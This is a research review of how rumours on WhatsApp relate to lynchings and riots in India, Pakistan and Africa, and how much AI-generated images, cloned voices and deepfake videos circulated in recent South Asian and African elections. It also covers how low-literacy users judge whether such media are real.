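Neither side has data comparing people who joined a mob with similar neighbours who stayed at home, which would settle the matter. Banaji and Bhat reached participants through local contacts, so their ranking reflects what those users said about themselves and others. It also ranks people by how likely they are to spread messages, but someone with no smartphone can hear a rumour from a neighbour and join the crowd without forwarding anything. The earlier finding from Uttar Pradesh, that schooling made almost no difference to how far a person's messages travelled, is also about spreading messages rather than joining a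 mob.

Weak digital skills and attitudes towards outsiders probably matter at different stages. Weak skills make it easier to believe that a clip shows a kidnapping. Whether believers then call the police or beat a stranger to death depends more on how they regard outsiders and what consequences they expect. Teaching people to check pictures could help at the first stage, but would do little to stop people who forward a lie because they like it.

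### Does correcting a rumour reduce support for violence?

To test part of this directly, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024), in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, surveyed about 1,800 Hindus in western Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 people, nearly all Muslims, in Punjab, Pakistan, in late 2022. Interviewers visited people at home and gave them headphones, so relatives could not overhear and respondents did not need to read.

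Each person heard three short newscasts, modelled on real events, in which a rumour spread on social media and a mob attacked the accused. The Indian rumours were about a Muslim man abducting a Hindu woman, the transport of cow meat, and Muslims deliberately spreading COVID-19. The Pakistani rumours were about blasphemous posts, a burned Quran and torn religious posters.

A random half of the newscasts added that reporters from several television channels had investigated the rumour for a month and found it baseless. The researchers also varied whether the newscasts reported that the police had investigated the accused, reported that they had arrested the mob, or did not mention the police. In one story per country, some listeners saw a real tweet by a prime minister condemning such violence. After each newscast, listeners rated their support for the mob from 1 to 10.

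The corrections worked in both countries. The figures below come from the appendix to *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, except the two averages, which combine its overall mean with its estimate of the effect.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Average support without a correction | About 4.9 | About 2.4 |
| Average support with a correction | About 4.5 | About 2.0 |
| Drop in points | 0.42 | 0.47 |
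| Drop in SD | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Rise in wish to punish the mob, in SD | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Support fell by nearly the same number of points in both countries. The effect looks more than twice as large in Pakistan when measured in standard deviations because Pakistani answers varied much less. The researchers' headline figures are a fall of 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan. These percentages differ mainly because support started lower in Pakistan.

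Distrust of the other religion did not weaken the correction, although the researchers had expected prejudiced listeners to resist it. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the LSE study, that facts make no difference to people who already dislike the victim.

Cow rumours were the exception, because Indians who heard the correction believed the rumour less but supported the mob just as much. Narendra Modi's tweet against cow vigilantes did not change that support either, although Imran Khan's tweet reduced support in Pakistan. The researchers suspect that Indian listeners did not think Modi meant it. With a charge this political, people seem to have approved of the attack whether or not the accused had done anything.

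News that the police had arrested the mob made no overall difference to support for the mob. Among stories without a correction, however, news of the arrests reduced support in India, which is modest evidence for the argument about impunity.

The test conditions favoured corrections, since real fact-checks are seldom heard through headphones and backed by a month of reporting and the agreement of rival channels. The researchers measured support straight after each story, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. About a fifth of the Indian ratings of support are missing, against almost none in Pakistan, and people who declined to answer may have held different views. More importantly, the experiment measured approval, and few people who approve of a mob ever join one. Badrinathan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a rumour causes an attack or only serves as an excuse for it.

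### Elections, riots and epidemics in Africa

Rumours in African countries have accompanied the same kinds of harm, but researchers have rarely traced a particular message to what people did next.

Before Nigeria's 2019 election, social media users claimed that President Muhammadu Buhari had died and that a Sudanese double named Jubril had replaced him. Buhari publicly denied it in December 2018 and won a second term two months later. The election result does not show how many votes he lost because of the story, or whether the story circulated mainly among people who already opposed him. Nigerian politicians also rely on networks of supporters to post false claims and hate speech in WhatsApp groups by hand.

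Mob violence may depend little on messaging apps. In South Africa, attacks on foreigners killed 62 people in 2008, a year before WhatsApp existed. When violence broke out again in Johannesburg in September 2019, people shared old footage and clips from other countries as scenes of the attacks. Crowds in Nigeria then attacked South African-owned businesses, and South Africa temporarily closed its diplomatic missions there. The mislabelled clips may have inflamed the anger, but foreigners really had been attacked, so some retaliation might well have happened anyway.

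Health rumours can lead people to harm themselves or attack others. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization reported in August 2014 that at least two Nigerians had died after drinking salt water, which was rumoured to protect against the disease. The next month, villagers in Womey, Guinea, killed eight members of a team that had come to teach people about Ebola. Many feared that such visitors were spreading it. Few people in rural Guinea had smartphones, so this rumour must have travelled largely by word of mouth.

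In 2018, during an Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo. About a quarter did not believe that the outbreak was real. People who believed false claims were less willing to accept a vaccine or seek formal medical care, and so were people who distrusted the authorities. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether the false beliefs and distrust came before the reluctance. Someone who distrusts the government, perhaps after years of armed conflict, may for that reason both believe the rumour and refuse the vaccine.

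### Paying people to avoid WhatsApp media

Experiments can show whether rumours cause riots, but researchers cannot ethically spread rumours to find out. A team led by Tiago Ventura instead paid people to see fewer of them.

The first trial took place in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election, with more than 700 WhatsApp users. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, randomly assigned some of them to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, video and audio for three weeks and not to open any during that time. A few days after the vote, the researchers showed all the participants eight headlines, four true and four false, and asked which they had seen before and which they believed.

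People who had avoided media recalled 0.38 SD fewer of the false rumours. They also recalled fewer true stories, though the drop was smaller. They were no better at telling true from false, and their political polarisation and wellbeing did not change.

That average combined two opposite effects. People who normally received political content several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became worse, perhaps because they lost what little true news they had been getting. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, also describe the trial as too small to detect modest effects, and expect larger effects among the most exposed users.

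The team therefore repeated the trial before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, with a stronger, four-week treatment. Some participants avoided media as before, while others limited their total time on WhatsApp. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura, 2025) gives the daily limit as 5 minutes, although its abstract gives 10. A comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days. Of the 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 finished: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil.

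The result was much the same. Participants saw less misinformation and less abusive political talk, but also less political news. They judged headlines no more accurately, and their feelings about parties, leaders and other ethnic or religious groups did not change. Unlike participants in the 2022 trial, they reported feeling happier and less anxious, especially those who spent the time offline.

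These are the only experiments here that changed what people received on their own phones, and two of the three countries are in the regions that matter most for low-literacy users. But the participants joined online, changed their app settings and let researchers monitor their compliance. People who need help to dial a number could hardly have taken part, so the trials provide little evidence about users like the cleaner in Delhi.

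### How small average effects and killings fit together

The trials do not contradict the record of lynchings, because they were too small and short to detect events that rare. If each of the 69 attacks counted by IndiaSpend involved 200 people, there were 13,800 attackers over 18 months. Banaji and Bhat put the number of Indian WhatsApp users at more than 400 million in 2019, so even if every attacker used WhatsApp, about one user in 29,000 would have joined a mob. A trial would need to follow about 29,000 participants for 18 months to expect one attacker among them, whereas the 2024 trial followed 653 Indians for four weeks.

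Killings also depend on many believers being in one place at the same time. If a rumour reached 1,000 villages of 2,000 people and convinced 2% of residents, a survey across all the villages would find that belief had risen by two percentage points, which most trials would miss. But each village would have 40 frightened people, and a killing might occur in only one village, after a stranger stopped to offer a child a sweet.

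Averages can also hide a small group that reacts strongly, as the opposite effects on heavy and light users in Brazil suggest. The trials also changed how participants used their phones, but not how their neighbours did. A villager who stops opening videos still hears the kidnapping rumour at the tea stall. The trial would find that avoiding WhatsApp made no difference to that person, even if keeping the rumour from the whole village would have prevented an attack.

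The outcomes differ too. After the campaign ended, Ventura's team asked about parties and headlines, on which people have had years to form a view. A kidnapping rumour concerns an immediate danger to people's own children, and they may act on it before anyone can check it. An attitude survey a week later might show little trace of the panic.

The near-zero averages are compatible with rumours having caused the killings, but none of this proves that they did. The case for a causal role rests on the timing and spread of the attacks. Similarly, a trial finding that AI-made clips persuade people no better on average than older fakes would not show how dangerous a clip in the local dialect could be in a village that was already frightened.

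## How much AI-generated media reaches these users

Generative AI produced roughly 1.1% of the images in a large sample of WhatsApp group messages from Uttar Pradesh, according to *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026). Between March and July 2024, 3,547 people in nine districts donated 5.5 million messages from about 6,500 groups, including 2.1 million images, through a tool that removed names and blurred faces before anything left their phones. Before India's general election that year, many commentators had predicted a flood of deepfakes.

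This is the strongest available measurement, and it concerns synthetic media directly. But as in most of the earlier studies, the donors were a broad sample of users, not people like the cleaner in Delhi.

### From 0.7% to 1.1%

Inspecting all 2.1 million images by hand was impractical, so the researchers took a random tenth, about 210,000, and filtered them in stages. Gemma 3, an openly available AI model, screened the sample first, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the images Gemma flagged. Human experts then reviewed the remaining 3,158 images. This process identified 0.7% of the sample, or about 1,470 images, as AI-made, which implies that the experts rejected about half of the images they reviewed.

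Human review matters because nearly all the images on WhatsApp are real. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images, half of them AI-made. The model disagreed with the existing labels on 21.7% of the images. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of the sample) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the real ones (5.2% of the sample). These errors make the count of AI images too low in that sample but would make it far too high on WhatsApp. Among 10,000 images of which 110 are AI-made, the model would find about 74 and wrongly flag about 1,030 real ones, so using it alone would give an AI share of 11% instead of 1.1%.

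Human review cannot recover AI images that the first filter discarded. To estimate how many there were, Chauchard and Garimella tested the filter on a separate set of images of known origin and audited a sample of the discards. If such an audit found 4 AI images per 1,000 discards, the roughly 207,000 discarded images would contain about 830 more AI images. That would bring the total to 2,300, or 1.1% of the sample, and mean that the filter caught about 64% of the AI images. The researchers' 95% interval for the share of AI images is 0.9% to 1.8%.

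Even the corrected figure is a lower bound, because it allows for the first filter's mistakes but not for AI images that GPT-4o or the experts wrongly rejected. The first filter caught 98% of test images from Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, but only 49% from the more photorealistic FLUX.1. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, after the donations ended, so this weakness matters less for the 2024 figure than it would for a new study using the same method.

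### Mostly greetings and gods

Of the AI images, 67% were phatic, meaning that people send them to keep in touch rather than to share information. These included good-morning messages, motivational quotes and devotional pictures. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, about 1% were hate speech, and misinformation was rare.

The average donor would have received about 590 images over the five months, six or seven of them AI-made. Only about one donor in four would have received an explicitly political AI-made image. By contrast, *Images and misinformation in political groups* found that about 13% of images in public Indian groups around the 2019 election were known misinformation, mostly old photographs out of context, photoshopped pictures and memes. The comparison is loose because public political groups differ from family groups.

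People seem to use AI mainly to make kinds of content that already circulated on WhatsApp. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India*, an earlier study by the same two researchers (Chauchard and Garimella, 2022), found that even local party groups shared more greetings and entertainment than anything else. In the 2024 data, religious groups and groups supporting Hindu nationalism or the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had about twice as many AI images as their share of the sample would predict.

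The few misleading items were mostly idealised pictures of infrastructure and pseudoscientific health claims. An earlier, smaller study, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, examined about 2,000 viral items that some 400 WhatsApp users in three villages received between August and October 2023, and found fewer than a dozen made with AI. Some were attractive pictures of a railway station that people passed off as the new one in Ayodhya, a Hindu pilgrimage city. Another showed prime minister Narendra Modi's likeness as if it were a natural phenomenon in Fiji. Garimella points out that a digitally literate person may easily spot such a picture, while a first-time internet user may not.

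The breakdown by type is less certain than the total. If it is based on the 1,470 detected images, then 3.7% is only about 54 images, and the finding that 84% of partisan AI images favoured the BJP comes from about 46. The third of AI images that the filter missed may also contain more deception than those it caught, because photorealistic images are both the hardest to detect and the most useful for deceiving people.

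### Why there was so little

Chauchard and Garimella offer several reasons for the low numbers. Making a convincing fake took time and skill in 2024, while a mislabelled old video needed neither and was often more persuasive. Recipients distrusted the glossy look of AI pictures. Parties already had large networks of people to distribute whatever they made, so their ability to produce content was never what limited them.

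They found that AI images were less likely than others to reach WhatsApp's "Forwarded many times" label, which supports the point about glossiness. The difference may partly reflect subject matter, since a greeting contains no warning to pass on, whether or not AI made it. Comparing AI greetings with ordinary greetings would separate the two explanations.

Others stress legal and reputational risks. In *Generative Propaganda*, Indian influencers and consultants said they feared arrest, defamation suits and losing clients. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media company, stopped creating for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry, and later put visible watermarks on his work. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, sees little such restraint among politicians. In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200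 people asked Indian parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media, and no party did. He argues that parties used little of it because they lacked the technology and the capacity.

If skill and cost were the obstacle, use should have risen quickly in later elections as the tools improved, whereas fear of the law should have meant that the rise came mostly from anonymous accounts. In 2025 and 2026, use rose quickly and official party accounts took part, which favours Waghre's reading. Fear of the law may still restrain individual influencers, who have more to lose from an arrest than a ruling party does.

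### Cloned voices and dubbed speeches

Indian campaigns used a great deal of AI in 2024 that a count of WhatsApp images would miss. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that they made more than 50 million automated calls in cloned voices of political leaders in the two months before the vote, at an estimated eighth of the cost of a call centre. *Democracy vs Deepfakes* (DiResta, 2026) repeats the 50 million figure but describes it as reported, and its origin is unclear. If each call went to a different voter, the calls would have reached roughly one in twenty of India's 970 million or so registered voters.

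Calls like these suit people who read little and ration data, because they work on the cheapest phones. They are a borderline case of deception, since the leader agreed to the voice clone but listeners may think the leader recorded the message personally or is on the line. *Generative Propaganda* puts such cases in a separate category, in which a politician authorises a flattering portrayal and the audience is not told about the AI. The category includes holiday greetings in a candidate's voice and speeches dubbed into languages the candidate does not speak. In Tamil Nadu, a party showed its youth conference an AI-generated video of its former leader Muthuvel Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018.

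Much of the other material made no attempt to fool anyone. New Lines Magazine describes social media users making a cloned Modi sing Bollywood and Punjabi hits. One consultant told the *Generative Propaganda* team that he had made a picture of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so that viewers would know it was artificial, and that it still delivered its message. That works for viewers who recognise the style, but the interviews were with makers, so they don't show whether first-time internet users do.

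Indian fact-checkers set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024 to examine suspicious recordings that people send it on WhatsApp. The unit saw few deepfakes during the Lok Sabha election but more AI audio tracks, according to ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*. In November 2024, the day before voting ended in the state of Maharashtra, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked phone conversations implicating rivals in a scam. Two fact-checking organisations judged at least three of the clips to be AI-generated. Waghre reports that they were still online in January 2026.

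Counting images leaves out all of this, as well as video. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella found that video made up 21% of the messages they analysed from donations made in Uttar Pradesh during the same election, and images 35%. Their selection includes every viral message, so it overstates video's share of ordinary traffic, but viral messages matter most here.

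### India after 2024

The later counts come from fact-checkers, journalists and monitors of public pages. None of them sampled private messages, so there is no later figure to compare with the 1.1%.

The longest series is from BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation. The figures below are from *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026), except the 2024 total, which is calculated from the other numbers in its row.

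| Year | Fact-checks involving AI | All fact-checks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 108 | About 1,290 | 8.35% |
| 2025 | 219 | 1,067 | 20.5% |

The number of AI items doubled from 2024 to 2025, but their share rose about two and a half times because BOOM published fewer fact-checks overall. If BOOM had published as many fact-checks in 2025 as in 2024, the 2025 share would have been about 17%.

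Of the 219 items, 78 were what BOOM calls slop, meaning mass-produced filler posted to attract clicks. Examples include footballer Lionel Messi at the Maha Kumbh, a huge Hindu festival, and a 120-foot snake that frightened pilgrims there. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians. Many were posted after the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, including some that showed military leaders making false admissions about the conflict. During the Bihar state election that autumn, BOOM debunked 77 claims, 9 of which were deepfakes of political leaders.

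Alt News checked 39 AI-made videos or images in the same year, less than a fifth of BOOM's number. Both cover the same country, so the gap shows how much these totals depend on staffing and on what editors choose to check.

Bihar's parties also made AI material openly. One party had a team of seven or eight video editors, who worked with a 100-member social media unit and a few free tools. The team told BOOM that, by its own estimate, its memes and animated advertisements reached nearly 70 million people a month, equivalent to more than half the state's population.

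The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* reports a keyword search that found 19 unlabelled AI videos linked to four of the Indian state elections held in spring 2026. Some were on official accounts of the BJP, the Congress party and the DMK, a Tamil party. In Assam, the BJP's account posted one that showed the chief minister shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. The video was threatening whether or not viewers believed the scene had happened, and the party deleted it after protests.

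An audit of Assam alone found far more, according to The Observation Post, which cites it through another news site. The auditors traced 273 coordinated accounts that had published 432 AI-made posts, including 31 deepfakes of the opposition leader Gaurav Gogoi. The posts drew 45.4 million views, an average of about 105,000 each. The auditors put the network's combined reach at 407 million, but Assam has fewer than 40 million people, so that figure must count the same users many times or include many people elsewhere. The view count is more useful, though it also includes repeat viewings. The audit's 432 posts don't conflict with The Quint's 19, because The Quint's keyword search found only posts that matched the chosen words, while the auditors followed accounts and collected what they posted.

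### Bangladesh's five totals

Bangladesh voted on 12 February 2026, and at least five totals for AI-made content are in circulation.

Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, written for the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab, combines the work of nine fact-checking organisations. They debunked 1,185 political falsehoods in ten weeks, 150 of them AI-made. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) also relies on fact-checks but reports 72 cases. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) cites nearly 97 cases that the Daily Star newspaper found on Facebook. Islam and Abrar's *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* counts posts instead. It reports more than 800 uploads in 15 days from 21 Facebook pages that regularly published AI videos and from their linked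 YouTube and TikTok accounts. DigiBanglaTech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026) reports that election officials identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Global Voices | 72 | AI cases in fact-checks about parties, politicians and the vote |
| Daily Star, in Global Voices | Nearly 97 | AI items on Facebook |
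| Raso | 150 | AI items among falsehoods debunked by nine organisations |
| Islam and Abrar | Over 800 | Uploads of AI videos, including copies on several platforms |
| DigiBanglaTech | 86,000 | Probably posts that a monitoring system analysed |

The 86,000 figure is almost certainly a misunderstanding, and probably counts posts that AI analyzed rather than posts it generated. Officials obtained it from eMonitor+, the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) monitoring platform, with data up to 2 February. UNDP's *United Nations Support to the 13th National Parliamentary Electoral Cycle of Bangladesh* (2026) states that AI and human monitors had "processed and analyzed" more than 93,430 posts on the platform by 3 February.

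The gap between 150 and 800 reflects how little of the AI material fact-checkers deal with. The 21 pages alone posted about 38 AI videos a day on Facebook, while the nine organisations together debunked about two AI items a day. Most of the videos made no checkable claim. For example, an invented shopkeeper complains that party men eat without paying, and a generated village woman explains why she prefers a party's symbol. Some viewers thought these people were real, and one thanked the "uncle" in a video for his support.

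AI accounted for about 12% of the election falsehoods in Raso's data. The Dhaka Tribune puts AI's share at 16%, behind out-of-context material at 24% and fake photocards at 21%. A fake photocard imitates a news outlet's headline graphic, usually with a false quotation. More than half of Raso's cases were fake photocards.

Photocards have little effect on people who cannot read them. Nearly seven in ten of the AI items were videos, compared with only 30% of all the election cases. If these percentages have the same base, AI produced about 27% of the debunked election videos. For voters who watch but do not read, AI's share of the problem was therefore perhaps twice the overall 12%.

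Evidence from the last two days before polling, when campaigning was illegal, supports the argument about cost. Falsehoods rose to six or seven times their early January level, with rumours of cancelled voting and candidates withdrawing. AI items also rose, but only to five or six a day. Raso suggests that short written claims were quicker to produce. This matters because video generators were already cheap and good by early 2026.

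### Uganda and Pakistan

The evidence on African elections consists of individual cases, with no totals. Before Uganda voted in January 2026, a video with AI-generated audio made President Yoweri Museveni appear to beg for one last term. allAfrica's *Manipulated Video Shows President Yoweri Museveni Pleading With Ugandans to Vote* traced the video by examining its footage and sound. Women candidates faced deepfakes and AI-generated images, according to Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda's 2026 elections* (2026). Gore (2026), in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda's 2026 Elections*, mentions fabricated blog posts, altered images and manipulated videos that local fact-checkers examined, but gives no numbers.

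A full count would have been hard to make in Uganda because the authorities cut the internet two days before the vote, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Ugandan reporters managed to cover the latest election*. Nobody could monitor social media normally at the same stage of the election that false claims peaked in Bangladesh's.

In Pakistan's 2024 election, fake videos showed Imran Khan and other leaders of his party announcing a boycott of the vote (Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections*). Supporters who believed the videos would have stayed at home, which makes this use of fake video more dangerous than most. There is no figure for how many people saw them.

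### Why the measures disagree

AI accounts for about 1% of images in private groups and 12% to 20% of recent fact-checks in South Asia, while counts of AI incidents range from a handful to hundreds. These figures can all be correct. Suppose a hypothetical district receives 100,000 images in a month, of which 1,100 are AI-made, nearly all greetings. Another 2,000 images are misleading, and 40 of those are AI-made. Local fact-checkers have time to check 50 items, and 10 of the ones they choose are AI-made. Newspapers write about three of those 10. AI then accounts for 1.1% of images, 2% of misleading images and 20% of fact-checks, and a database of incidents has three entries.

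Fact-checkers choose items that are spreading in public, that readers ask about and that they can settle, so the items they check are not a random sample. An AI-generated video of a famous person meets all three criteria, while a true photograph with a subtly false caption may not. Some services seek out AI content, such as the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, whose tip line asks for audio and video that people suspect is AI-generated. It had reviewed hundreds of files within months (World Economic Forum (2024)). In contrast, only 2% of the election stories that Google's Project Shakti reviewed in 2024 involved deepfakes or other AI content, according to Tech Policy Press.

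Other selection effects lower the share. *Generative Propaganda* notes that few Indian and Taiwanese fact-checkers were active on short-video apps, and that most video platforms have no tool for tracing a clip to its source. People who read little use these apps most. Detectors also perform worse on compressed files and in local languages, so fact-checkers may leave some suspicious voice notes unresolved.

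The rising share probably still reflects a real increase, since it appears in many places at once. In Europe, EDMO (2026), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that a record 16% of 1,605 fact-checks around the end of 2025 were about AI content. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) puts AI's share at 31% of 2,189 claims worldwide from January to April 2026, though ImageWhisperer is an image-verification site and does not claim that its sample is representative.

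Incident databases depend on what the press reports. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, builds its entries from news articles. One entry, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Attributes Statements to Indian Home Minister* (2025), rests on a single BOOM fact-check and is classed as a hazard because no harm had yet followed. The video appears in both BOOM's total and the OECD's, so adding the two would count it twice. Neither total would include a cloned-voice recording that circulates only in village WhatsApp groups.

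None of these measures shows how many people saw an item. A fact-checker's tally counts a clip with fifty views the same as one with a million. In Bangladesh, an AI-generated video showed a man in army uniform urging viewers to support a particular party. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* found that the clip had passed a million views and 26,000 shares, and that it was still online four days after the army had warned the public about such videos.

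## How people judge synthetic voices and videos

The invented army officer in Bangladesh drew a million views, but the view count doesn't show how many viewers thought he was real. That depends on the cues they used. Many first-time users judge a message by who sent it and whether it sounds true, and an old video with a false caption could pass both tests long before generative AI. Generative AI can also show a familiar face or voice saying something new, in the listener's own language and with few visible mistakes.

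The best experiment comparing deepfakes with other false messages found the two about equally believable. Its participants were Americans. None of the studies below made the same comparison among people with low literacy, and the result could well be different for them.

### Who sent it and whether it fits

*It Matches My Worldview* (Shahid, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) is the closest look at how Indian users judge AI-made video. In July and August 2021, the researchers interviewed 36 social media users, 21 from villages in north India and 15 from cities. A few hours before each interview, they sent the participant four ten-second Hindi clips over WhatsApp, all with deliberately dull speech. One was a real clip of the film star Shah Rukh Khan. The researchers made the other three with AI, altering the lips of the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar and the actor Pankaj Tripathi to match new audio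 in two clips and swapping the face of a television news anchor in the third.

Most participants noticed nothing odd about the clips. Even after the interviewers told them that some were fake, only one of the 36 sorted all four correctly, fewer than the two or so expected from guessing. About a third thought all four were real.

More than three quarters had not known deepfakes existed. For many of them, a "fake video" meant a prank, a false health claim or real footage with a misleading story. Someone who understands fake videos this way can be quite wary of them and still never wonder whether Tendulkar said those words.

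Several participants trusted a clip because of where it came from. Krittika, a 40-year-old village woman (all names are pseudonyms), said she never received fake videos because only her personal contacts had her number. Smita, a 35-year-old teacher, expected none because her groups were about education. The low-paid workers interviewed in Pakistan also trusted messages from their friends. But friends and relatives can forward deepfakes just as they can forward older fakes. Knowing who sent a clip is therefore no better a guide to AI-made fakes than to older ones, and it becomes a worse guide only when someone clones the voice of a friend or relative.

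Existing beliefs have a similar effect. Some participants said they watched passively and paid more attention to whether a video matched their views than to whether anyone had tampered with it. Smita said of videos she agreed with, "I will definitely share it even if it's fake." People can use AI to make a clip that suits any prejudice, but they can also do this by recaptioning an old riot video.

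Seeing a deepfake repeatedly may make people more likely to believe it. *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024), a survey across eight countries, found that people who had seen a deepfake before were more likely to think it accurate than people seeing it for the first time. The survey cannot rule out that people who already believed such things were more likely to have come across the clip. If repetition is the cause, a message that someone receives from three family groups would become more believable each time, as would an ordinary rumour.

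When the Indian participants did doubt a clip, they had few ways to check it. None of the rural participants looked anything up online. Three women showed suspicious videos to a husband or brother. Some participants read the comments, which often left them more confused because other viewers disagreed about whether the video was fake.

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women (2026)* describes a similar reliance on social cues. One interviewee, who had travelled around the country for an NGO, said most people she met did not know such content could exist. Another said she could not always tell whether an upsetting image had been edited, did not always have the energy to check, and knew of no tool that would help.

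Neither set of interviews covers people like the cleaner in Delhi. Fourteen of the 15 city participants in India had a degree. Shahid and colleagues list 14 degree holders among the 21 villagers, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that about half had less than 12 years of schooling. Some were new to smartphones, but nearly all could read.

Surveys can miss the target group by even more. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wasi, Priti and colleagues, 2025) set out to study deepfakes in "low-tech environments" and collected 73 responses in Bangladesh. All but one respondent had higher education, and only one lived in a rural area. In this sample of mostly urban students, everyone had at least heard of deepfakes, and 70% said they cross-checked information.

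### Familiar voices, local speech and visible flaws

Of the cues people use to judge whether a recording is real, AI most affects the reliability of a familiar voice. A forger can use a voice clone to make a politician say anything, while a cheapfake can only show that politician in existing footage.

*Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026), a project summary from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes an experiment in which researchers played true and false news stories to people with low digital literacy, all as audio deepfakes. The researchers randomly varied the story and the public figure whose voice delivered it. Because the wording of each story stayed the same, any difference in how much listeners believed it from one speaker to another would come from the voice. The summary reports no results. The experiment also did not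 include the stories as text or in a genuine voice, so it cannot measure how much the use of AI affects belief.

Familiarity with a speaker can also protect people. Shahid and colleagues cite earlier research in which viewers were better at spotting deepfakes of well-known politicians and celebrities than of strangers. A district health officer is probably easier to impersonate than a prime minister because listeners have heard the officer's voice less often, although none of the experiments here tested local figures.

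People's judgments also depend on the type of recording. According to notes on a conference talk about Pakistan, published on the media research blog snurb.info, deepfakes there circulate alongside genuine leaked calls and phone taps, which makes the fakes more believable. People also expect leaked calls to sound bad, so crackle that would seem suspicious in a studio interview seems normal and can hide the faults of a cloned voice. The clips that the BJP posted in Maharashtra in 2024 were of this type.

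Forgers used to struggle to imitate local speech. Before Pakistan's election in February 2024, Imran Khan's party produced a rally speech in a clone of his voice and labelled it as AI. One of the organisers told Dawn that it took 36 attempts in Urdu to reach 65% accuracy in diction, and added, "People can tell it's not real." That was nearly three years ago, and forgers can probably do better now. Smaller languages and village dialects may still give some protection, because developers have fewer recordings of them to train on.

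Most advice on spotting deepfakes concerns visible flaws, such as lips out of step with the words or a blurred face. More than half of the Indian participants knew that people edit videos but expected the results to look bad, so a clean picture reassured them. Many rural participants trusted even crude fakes because they blamed the glitches, broken-up picture and mismatched sound on a poor network connection, a sensible guess given the connections they had. Most participants paid more attention to the words than to the picture. "I just hear what the person is saying in the video," said Aditi, a 34-year-old city resident.

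Journalists also miss these flaws. In mid-2025, a clip appeared to show analysts at an Israeli news channel running from their studio during an Iranian strike. Asia News Network's *AI deepfakes* lists ghostly movements, impossibly smooth camera motion and flat sound among the signs that it was fake, but many Pakistani outlets broadcast it as real.

Newer generators leave fewer flaws. In the largest listening test so far (Müller and Choong 2026, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*), 1,768 people played an online game, judging whether English clips were real or fake. Random guessing would catch 50% of the fakes. Participants caught 75.4% of those from an older family of speech generators, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can use.

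Digital skill made little difference in this game. People who rated their computer skills from 1 to 4 out of 5 scored about 67% at every level, and only those who rated themselves 5 did better, at 72%. Non-native speakers of English did about as well as native speakers. Novices who seek out an audio research game are not typical, so this is weak evidence about first-time users. Still, if nobody hears the flaws in synthetic voices very well, better generators remove a cue that skilled listeners could barely use and that the rural Indian participants mostly ignored.

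Skill seems to matter more when viewers can use outside knowledge. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, reports that in an American experiment, people with more political knowledge and better digital skills were consistently better at telling deepfakes of politicians from authentic videos. They may have known what a given senator would plausibly say, whereas the clips in the listening game had no such context.

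### Video, audio and text

Synthetic video may be dangerous partly because it is video. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) tested this with 180 people from urban and rural areas in and around Delhi and Patna. Interviewers approached people in public places and showed each of them one false story on a phone, as if it had arrived in a WhatsApp group. Each person was randomly assigned a video, audio or text version.

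In one of the three stories, a factory appeared to make rice out of plastic. In another, villagers had caught a supposed terrorist with weapons taped to his body. He was actually a rejected lover, apparently planning to attack his former girlfriend. The third used a slowed-down recording to make the politician Arvind Kejriwal sound drunk. None involved AI, and the Kejriwal clip is a clear example of a cheapfake.

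People believed the videos most and were also more willing to share them. *Fake news as video*, an article from the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama, reports that 58% of people believed the story as a video, 48% as audio and 33% as text. With about 60 people per format, the gap between video and text is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between video and audio is six people and could easily be.

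Sundar and colleagues explain the result with the realism heuristic, a rule of thumb that if something seems real, it is credible. Watching a video also takes up attention that a reader could use to question the story. But all three stories were false, so the experiment could not show whether people are also worse at telling true stories from false ones in video than in text.

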